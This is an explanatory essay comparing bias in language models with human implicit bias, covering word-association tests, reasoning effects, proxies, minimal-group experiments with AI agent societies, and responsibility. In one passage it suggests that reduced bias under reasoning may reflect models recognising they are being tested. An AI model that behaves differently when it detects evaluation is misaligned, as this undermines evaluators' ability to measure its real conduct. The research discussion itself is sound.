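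They tested the idea by replacing the model's vectors for "black" and "white" in the indirect prompts with vectors from a phrase that was clearly about race. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also trained the model's earlier layers on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms, which lowered the figure to 42.3% and reduced bias on direct prompts from 61.1% to 11.5%.

The first experiment is better evidence for the explanation because it changed only the vectors for the two words. The training examples also described racial disparities at work, so they may have taught the model to be cautious about stereotypes in general. The 8B model was also openly biased to begin with, so it is an imperfect stand-in for the 70B model.

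If a model takes the words to mean colours, it is also unclear whether its answers express a racial bias, because English often uses black for bad things and white for good ones. Sun's team counts a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. This is a reasonable way to judge the effect on readers, but it doesn't establish that the model associates Black people with guilt. The result with names suggests that this model did not do so consistently. Bai's team similarly found weaker bias with African names than with the word "black".

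### Letting the model reason first

Researchers usually prompt models for only the pairings, and *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives this as part of the reason they call the bias implicit. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested what happens when models reason before they answer. They used 15 of the stereotypes on which Bai's team had found bias and ran each test 50 times per model and condition.

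| Model | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| All together | 0.488 | 0.299 |

With reasoning switched on, Claude's share of stereotypical pairings fell from about 79% to 59%. This is the clearest evidence of a reduction, because the researchers compared the same model with and without reasoning, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

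Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to have a more general effect. Asking people to explain their thinking can disrupt their intuitive grasp of statistical patterns, and other researchers had found a similar effect in language models. If implicit bias comes from patterns of co-occurrence, reasoning might weaken associations of every kind.

To check this, they used neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. For example, "restore" often occurs near words like "peace" and "health", and "cause" near words like "damage" and "illness". When asked directly, the models rated the two groups similarly, but they tended to pair pleasant words with the "restore" group and unpleasant words with the "cause" group. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model.

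Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply values they learned in post-training, which cover race and gender but not the connotations of "restore". Their results would look much the same if the models had merely recognised that they were being tested for bias. A list that pairs "black" and "white" with crime is easier to recognise as a bias test than one that pairs "restore" and "cause" with pleasant words. The race and guilt test also showed the largest reduction, and the smallest was for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

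The skin-tone result fits Sun's idea that safeguards fail when a prompt does not seem to be about people. Reasoning might help a model notice that such a prompt is about people, but Llama 3.3, a close relative of the models that Sun's team studied, did not improve at all.

### Associations without a forced choice

In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) used free associations instead of forced choices. In an earlier project, people had seen cue words, about 12,000 in all, and given the first three words that came to mind for each, with 100 responses to each cue. Researchers later gave the same task to three language models: Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku.

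Abramski's team turned each set of answers into a network, in which two words are linked more strongly if one often prompted the other. They simulated how activation spreads from a starting word. Suppose "feminine" starts with 100 units of activation and has only two links, to "gentle" (strength 30) and "strong" (strength 10). It keeps half its activation and passes on the rest in proportion to the strength of the links, so "gentle" receives 37.5 units and "strong" 12.5. In the next step, "gentle" passes half of its units to its own neighbours, perhaps including "compassionate". After many steps, the amount that reaches "compassionate" shows how closely it is connected with "feminine" in the network. The researchers compare this with the amount that arrives from "masculine".

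All four networks contained gender stereotypes, which were strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. The religion test measured whether each group was linked with positive or negative words. "Muslim" had relatively negative links in the human network and more positive ones in all three models, and differences between religions were larger in the models than in the human network. For sexual orientation, the human network had almost no difference between groups, while the models had clearer differences. "African" had relatively negative links in all four networks.

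These comparisons have an advantage over comparisons of WEAT or word-pairing scores with the IAT, because people and models did the same task. Abramski and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected some biases, which could explain the result for "Muslim", but they did not compare models from before and after post-training. The human network has about 317,000 links and Haiku's has about 65,000, so some differences may reflect how varied the answers were. The human network also combines answers from many people, so it describes the associations of a population rather than those of any one person.

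### Choosing the prompts

In May 2024, after Bai's team released an early version of their study, Jessica Hullman argued in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* that the results should not surprise anyone. Post-training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of prompt, but doesn't guarantee how it will respond to others. There are so many possible prompts that researchers can easily find some that reveal a large bias, and the size of the effect depends on which ones they choose. Hullman also argued that removing every difference between groups would not be a sensible aim, because if more women than men do yoga, for example, a model should probably know that.

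She suggests considering how likely a task is to occur and comparing the model with whoever would otherwise do the work. By this standard, ranking résumés is a better test than pairing "Julia" or "Ben" with "wedding", which few users would ask a chatbot to do. Bai and colleagues themselves present the word test as a first indication of where to look for discrimination, and warn against comparing its scores directly with human IAT scores.

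The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025. The results vary so much with the model, the wording and the use of reasoning that they are a poor guide to the models released in late 2026.

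## Are machine bias and human implicit bias the same kind of thing?

Language models can match human scores on tests borrowed from psychology, but similar scores can have different causes. The argument that machine bias and human implicit bias are the same kind of thing therefore relies on where each comes from and what it does:

1. Human implicit bias comes largely from learning regularities in experience.
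2. Models acquire biased associations by learning regularities in data.
3. States with the same origin and the same role in judgement are of one kind.
4. The two biases are therefore of one kind, so lessons about detecting and correcting one carry over to the other.

The last step also assumes that things of the same kind respond to the same tests and remedies. A reader could accept all the earlier steps and still reject this assumption.

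### Biases that no rule states

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a version of this argument in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020). She imagines an academic who helps his elderly colleague Jan join a Zoom interview and explains that Jan is old and that old people are bad with computers. A second academic also helps Jan, but she believes that old people are as good with computers as anyone else, and she can't explain why she thought Jan needed help.

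Johnson suggests that the second academic may have no unconscious belief about old people, and uses a simple program to show how that is possible. The program finds the past cases most similar to a new case and gives the new case the most common label among them. Suppose it has records of ten people. Those who are good with computers are aged 19, 24, 31, 38 and 66, and those who are bad with them are aged 35, 64, 70, 73 and 79. For a new person aged 72, the five nearest ages are 64, 66, 70, 73 and 79. Four of these five people are bad with computers, so the program predicts that the new person is too.

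The program consists of ten records, a way to measure distance and a rule for counting votes. It contains no statement that old people are bad with computers, but it treats them as if it did. If the labels were swapped, the same code would be biased against the young. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit". The second academic might also be comparing Jan with people she remembers, without forming a general view about the old. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson compares this to a chess player who knows the reason for each of her moves but is surprised when an opponent complains that she always brings her queen out early.

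Johnson's version does not require the two biases to have the same origin. On her functional account, a social bias is whatever leads from someone's group to a stereotypical conclusion about that person, however it arose. This avoids some objections about learning but makes the kind very broad. Social bias, so defined, includes the first academic's openly stated belief, and her wider kind, bias in general, includes the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. A program and a prejudiced person can therefore both be biased in her sense without being much alike.

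### The proxy problem

Johnson adds a third academic, who ignores Jan's age. He knows that Jan trusts Fox News, an American television channel whose typical viewer was about 65, and concludes that Jan is bad with computers. Telling him to ignore age would change nothing, because trust in Fox News is a proxy attribute for age. A program behaves the same way if its developers remove age from the data but leave in viewing habits.

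Proxies are hard to remove because they often carry useful information. Johnson's human example is a committee hiring philosophers that tries to avoid gender bias by hiding applicants' names and relying on their publications. But women wrote only about 14% to 16% of published philosophy papers, according to a count she cites, although they made up about 25% of philosophy faculty. The committee will therefore still tend to favour men. If it ignores publications, it loses what many people would regard as good evidence of ability.

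A lending program has the same problem. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in the north of a town, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and 90 of the 100 would repay a loan. In the south, it has 20 applicants from group A and 80 from group B, and only 40 of the 100 would repay. The bank lends to anyone who is more likely than not to repay.

| | With postcodes | Without postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | Everyone in the north | Everyone |
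| Group A approved | 80% | 100% |
| Group B approved | 20% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 150 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

If the bank removes the postcodes, it treats both groups the same but makes 20 fewer correct decisions. Adding each applicant's income might make up some of the difference, but income could be a proxy too.

Johnson concludes that people and programs face the same dilemma, and that it has no purely algorithmic solution. The trade-off is less fixed than the table suggests, because it depends on what someone chooses to count as a correct decision. Johnson notes that academic standards of success already reflect the inequalities that kept women from publishing. A committee that valued other contributions might lose nothing by giving publications less weight.

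It is also hard to say which useful attributes are proxies. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests several definitions on imaginary cases. Under one, from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, an attribute is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected group. If members of both groups in the bank's town repay equally often within each district, postcodes predict repayment for some other reason, such as local wealth, and so are not proxies. Johnson has since proposed a definition under which postcodes are proxies if past discrimination, such as redlining, explains why they pick out the people they do.

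The definitions give the opposite results for an insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information but does use membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts insurance claims only because it correlates with the disease, but no history of discrimination explains why patients join. Johnson's newer definition also seems to exclude her own Fox News case, unless past discrimination against old people explains it. Hellman argues that the choice between definitions depends on what discrimination is and why certain attributes deserve protection, because calling something a proxy implies that we should treat it like the protected attribute.

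People and programs clearly share the proxy problem, but this is weak evidence that their biases are the same kind of thing. Hellman describes a Massachusetts law that gave veterans lifelong preference for state jobs. When the Supreme Court ruled on it in 1979, 97.7% of veterans were men. The law favoured men through an apparently neutral attribute, even though laws don't learn or form associations. Anything that selects people by such attributes in an unequal society can favour one group in the same way.

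The problem may also be worse in programs than in people. *Learning to Discriminate* considers a sentencing tool that has no access to defendants' race but learns a combination of other attributes that is a perfect proxy for it. The paper argues that, on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, this tool would be worse than an older one with an imperfect proxy.

### Loyalty to a group made up minutes ago

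Anyone who claims that implicit bias comes largely from experience has to explain why people favour groups they have no experience of. The psychologist Henri Tajfel demonstrated this favouritism in 1970 with 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The boys estimated numbers of dots, and the researchers then assigned them to groups, supposedly by their estimates but really at random. As FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* explains, participants in such experiments divide money between anonymous members of the two groups, and some options give their own group less money but a bigger lead. For example, a boy might choose between 12 pence for each group and 9 pence for his own group with 5 for the other. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel and his colleagues reported that boys tried to maximize the difference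 between the groups, even at the expense of other advantages.

The effect also appears on the IAT. In *Balanced Identity in the Minimal Groups Paradigm*, Dunham (2013) randomly assigned students to the "Copley" or "Dawson" group. The students studied the names of six fellow members for 45 seconds, practised sorting the names of both groups and then took an IAT that paired the names with positive and negative words. Although nobody had given them any evidence that either group was better, their average preference for their own group was 0.83 standard deviations, close to the 0.86 for white over Black faces in the large online sample.

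Familiarity may explain part of this result, because the students always learned their own group's names first, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In *Overlap in processing advantages for minimal ingroups and the self*, people matched shapes with labels faster when the shape stood for their own newly assigned group than when it stood for the other group, and the experiment involved no other group members.

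Dunham's results suggest how such a preference could still depend on earlier learning. Separate IATs showed that the students already associated themselves with positive words and had quickly come to associate themselves with their new group. The product of these two scores predicted 23% of the variation in their preference for the group. Existing associations may therefore spread to a new group through its link with the self, much as "nurse" and "aunt" had similar vectors because of their shared neighbour "she". But the students linked themselves to the group mainly because of an instruction, not a regularity they had observed.

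Tajfel and his colleagues also discuss the possibility that some societies teach a "generic" norm about how to treat outsiders. The Bristol boys would then have applied a familiar rule to unfamiliar groups. This explanation is consistent with the claim about experience, but if any favouritism without evidence counts as a learned general norm, it becomes hard to say what result could count against the claim. Comparing children from societies with different norms would be one way to test the claim.

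Language models allow a partial test, because researchers can control what the models see. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran about 4,400 small societies of AI agents, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main version, eight agents with arbitrary labels such as "Blue" and "Gold" divided points over ten rounds. Chen measured favouritism as the points, out of ten, that an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to a member of the other group.

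When GPT-4.1 mini agents had no history of earlier rounds, the group label increased their favouritism by 6.2 points if they had to give away all ten points, but by only 1.8 if they could keep some. Chen then wrote false histories of earlier rounds and hid the labels during the test that followed.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
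|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to their group. Most of the models in the experiment fit that description. Claude Opus 5.5 conformed when its group had been generous to outsiders but hardly at all when its group had favoured itself, so something from its training seems to have limited what it copied.

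These results show that a learned norm can produce group favouritism in a model, not that it does so in people. Favouritism dropped when agents could keep points, but this doesn't show that Tajfel's effect would disappear under the same conditions, because his boys never allocated money to themselves. According to *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, a minimal-group experiment requires choices that affect the groups but not the person who makes them. Chen's second version would not meet that requirement if it were run with people.

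### Feelings and reasons

Emotion is another possible source of human bias that machines may lack. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review of brain-recording research, describes implicit bias as the result of learning to associate social groups with feelings or beliefs. Someone who becomes tense when a Black man sits down beside her on a train has a feeling as well as an association between words. Johnson accepts that the comparison between human and machine bias would face a serious problem if human biases consisted partly of feelings and machines could not have any.

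This objection is better evidence that the two biases differ in kind than that they differ in origin, because people can learn from experience what to fear. It is also weaker for biases that involve little feeling, as an association between men and careers may. Machine bias is therefore a better match for human stereotypes than for dislike or fear.

A single telling fact can also reverse a person's implicit evaluation. But the way a bias changes doesn't show how it began. Someone can, for example, pick up a belief from repeated headlines and drop it after one good argument. Repeated experience can change biases too. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* reports that playing several rounds of a trust game reduced ethnic bias in trust. In such games, one player hands over money and finds out whether the other returns a fair share.

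The word "largely" in the first premise therefore matters. Experience seems to be a major source of people's associations with particular groups, but it is less clear that experience explains why people so readily divide the world into "us" and "them".

### Text is testimony

A language model learns about a group from what people have written, not from meeting its members. Suppose 30 of a town's 100 surgeons are women. Local reporters consider female surgeons unusual, so they mention the gender of 20 of the women but only 10 of the men. A reader who treated these mentions as a fair sample would conclude that two-thirds of surgeons are women. Other writing habits could just as easily make women seem rarer than they are.

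A person can also decide not to believe a source. Training by next-word prediction penalizes a model for failing to predict a slander just as it does for failing to predict a fact. The model may still learn that gossip sites and encyclopedias describe a group differently, since that helps it predict both, but the penalty doesn't require it to work out which description is true.

The best reply is that people rely on testimony too. Someone who has never met a Muslim may have strong associations with Islam from films and news reports, and Johnson mentions misleading media images as a source of bias in human perception. Models and people then differ in how much they rely on testimony, and the difference is greatest for groups that people meet every day and small for groups they know only by reputation.

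People also influence what they experience, whereas a model's developers choose its training text. This is a real difference in initial training, although children do not choose their parents, neighbourhood or language either. It matters less once a model is in use, because the model's choices can then determine what data it receives, as in the hiring game.

The second premise also needs a restriction, because not every biased program learned its bias. Johnson mentions one that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants. Its programmers had studied how staff chose applicants and wrote it to choose the same way. In 1988, the Commission for Racial Equality found that it had unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. The staff may have acquired their biases from experience, but the programmers wrote those biases into the program. The Open Encyclopedia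 of Cognitive Science cites an influential 1996 classification of three kinds of bias: those rooted in social institutions, those caused by technical constraints and those that arise when people use a system. Only biases that a model has learned from its data are candidates for comparison with human implicit bias.

### One function, several mechanisms

Things with the same function can work so differently that knowledge about one is of little use for the other. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, and it is useful to call them both clocks, but knowing that a sundial stops working at night doesn't help you work out that a watch needs a battery.

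The philosophers Muhammad Ali Khalidi and Joshua Mugg raise a similar doubt about human biases. According to Johnson, they think a cognitive kind needs a common causal process and that biases probably lack one. Johnson replies that her kind has a different purpose, which is to explain why any system that must draw conclusions from limited evidence will have biases, and that this explanation does not require a single mechanism. Both positions are reasonable, because they use the word "kind" differently. The narrower use matters more for the sameness argument. Remedies act on mechanisms, so a kind without a common mechanism gives little reason to expect common remedies.

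Johnson (2024) makes much the same point about people in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, using the example of a bias that leads from "he is a man" to "he is dangerous". In perception, the bias may rest on statistics, so that someone who sees a man is more likely to mistake an ambiguous object for a weapon. It may instead rest, in thought, on the assumption that men share a hidden essence that makes them dangerous.

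Children's predictions suggest how such an assumption works. In an experiment Johnson describes, children aged five to ten heard about a baby boy who grew up on an island inhabited only by women and girls. They still tended to predict that he would prefer toy trucks to tea sets. The children seemed to think that being a boy mattered more than the example of everyone around him.

The two forms of bias probably need different remedies. Johnson suggests that many counterexamples, such as pictures of female philosophers, can correct a bias that follows statistics. Someone who believes in a hidden essence can dismiss the same examples as exceptions. Explaining how a group's circumstances produce its typical behaviour may work better for that person. If two biases in one human mind can differ this much, a shared function does not show that a person and a program will respond to the same remedy.

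The mechanism large models use is also uncertain. The nearest-neighbour program keeps every example and never forms a general rule. A language model does not store its training text this way, and its weights might contain something closer to a stated stereotype. Researchers can weaken or restore a stereotype by changing particular internal vectors. This shows that those vectors affect the answer, but it does not show whether they encode a general claim. Nobody has established that most human implicit biases are "truly implicit" either, and Johnson claims only that some plausibly are.

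### One model, many characters

A model can answer as a nurse, a conservative voter or a pirate, depending on the prompt. In each trial, *Truth or Tribe* (2026) gives an agent a persona, or character description, and presents it with one peer whose persona is similar and one whose persona is different. The similar peer counts as the in-group, so a model's in-group can change from one trial to the next. Chen's results are an even clearer sign of instability. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 9 points after one history and the other group by 9 after another, so it seems odd to ask which group the model really prefers.

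People are less consistent than this objection assumes, since an individual's race IAT score can change considerably within days. A stable tendency can also produce different behaviour in different situations. For example, a person who always copies the people around her will be generous in one town and mean in another. On this view, we should describe a model's bias as a pattern across many prompts instead of a single attitude. Chen's figures for each model describe such a pattern, since they come from eight separate societies per condition.

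People still differ from the agents in an important way, because they carry memories from one town to the next, and those memories may change how they react there. Chen could give each agent a history, record its decision and then test it again with no trace of the earlier test. Researchers can therefore test how the same model would have behaved with a different past. Psychologists can only estimate this for people, by comparing individuals or groups who also differ in other ways.

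### Retraining, copying and answering for a bias

Lessons about correcting bias may not carry over between models and people, partly because developers can reset a model, edit its training text, switch off parts of its network and compare thousands of answers before and after. Nobody can do this to a person. Short exercises with people have usually had effects that faded within days, but they add only a few minutes to decades of experience, while retraining a model on altered text replaces everything the model learned from. A semester with a roommate of another race is a closer human equivalent to retraining, and it had a more lasting effect.

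Copying a biased model makes its bias more harmful as well as easier to study. Different employers' random prejudices largely cancel out, but if they all use the same model, an applicant may face the same prejudice everywhere. A test that is too unreliable to diagnose one employer could still be worth using on a model that makes decisions for all of them.

Ideas about where to look for bias have transferred well between research on people and research on machines. Psychologists' reaction-time tests inspired WEAT and the word-pairing test, and the study of proxies in programs gave Johnson a reason to question human evaluators who deliberately ignore gender. Remedies need fresh testing each time they are transferred. Johnson suggests borrowing the machine-learning technique of adding counterexamples until a proxy no longer predicts anything. In her example, a program learns from past candidates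 that people in feminine clothes do not become president. A developer can add invented counterexamples to the program's data, but changing the record that people learn from would require electing more women, which the bias itself makes harder.

People and machines differ most clearly in responsibility. Someone who learns that she has been marking down women's essays can apologise and hide the names in future, and she can deserve blame if she does nothing. If a lending program is biased, people would hold the bank or the developer responsible rather than punish the program. Johnson allows that theories of blame may give us reason to treat the two biases as entirely distinct. But responsibility seems to concern who must answer for a bias, not what the bias is, just as a dog bite is the same injury whether or not the dog has an owner. If so, a theory of what biases are cannot settle what we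 should do about them.

Individual responsibility is not all that matters for people either. In *Bias, Structure, and Injustice*, Zheng defends the importance of questions about individual responsibility in response to the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that social structures explain inequality better than individuals' attitudes do. If Haslanger is right, a biased manager and a biased program may both be minor causes of an inequality that housing, schools and laws maintain. Even then, the manager could help to change those structures.

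A person can also endorse or reject her own bias. Of the two academics who helped Jan because of her age, one stands by his reason and the other would presumably be embarrassed to discover hers. Models produce sentences that reject stereotypes, but post-training teaches them to, and the same models can still pair words in strongly biased ways. People's sincere statements can also conflict with their IAT scores, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that a model's rejection of stereotypes is empty.

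Another of Chen's experiments concerned cheating rather than prejudice. After a member of their own group cheated, nearly all agents based on most models gave up a point to disown the cheat publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share that did so fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. For these older models, disapproval depended heavily on what others approved of. Many people behave like that too, but some keep to a principle when their group abandons it, which is a large part of what it means to endorse a principle.

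### Where the comparison holds

| Respect | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leads from a person's group to a conclusion about that person | Holds | This is the role that Johnson's account identifies |
| Comes from learned regularities | Holds in part | Experience shapes stereotypes, but people favour new groups without evidence about them |
| Can work through proxies | Holds | Laws and paper forms can do so too |
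| Exists without a stored rule | Undecided | The mechanism is uncertain in people and in large models |
| Lets the learner influence its own evidence | Fails in initial training | Developers choose the text, though models can influence their evidence in use |
| Involves feelings | Undecided | Some human biases do, and nobody knows whether models can have feelings |
| Varies with the situation | Holds in part | Both vary, but a person keeps her memories |
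| Responds to counterexamples | Holds for some biases | A belief in a hidden essence can survive them |
| Allows copying, resetting and direct inspection | Fails | Only models allow all three |
| Belongs to someone who can take the blame | Fails | Responsibility for a program falls on people and organisations |
| Belongs to someone who can endorse or reject it | Undecided | A model's stated rejection may not reflect a stable commitment |
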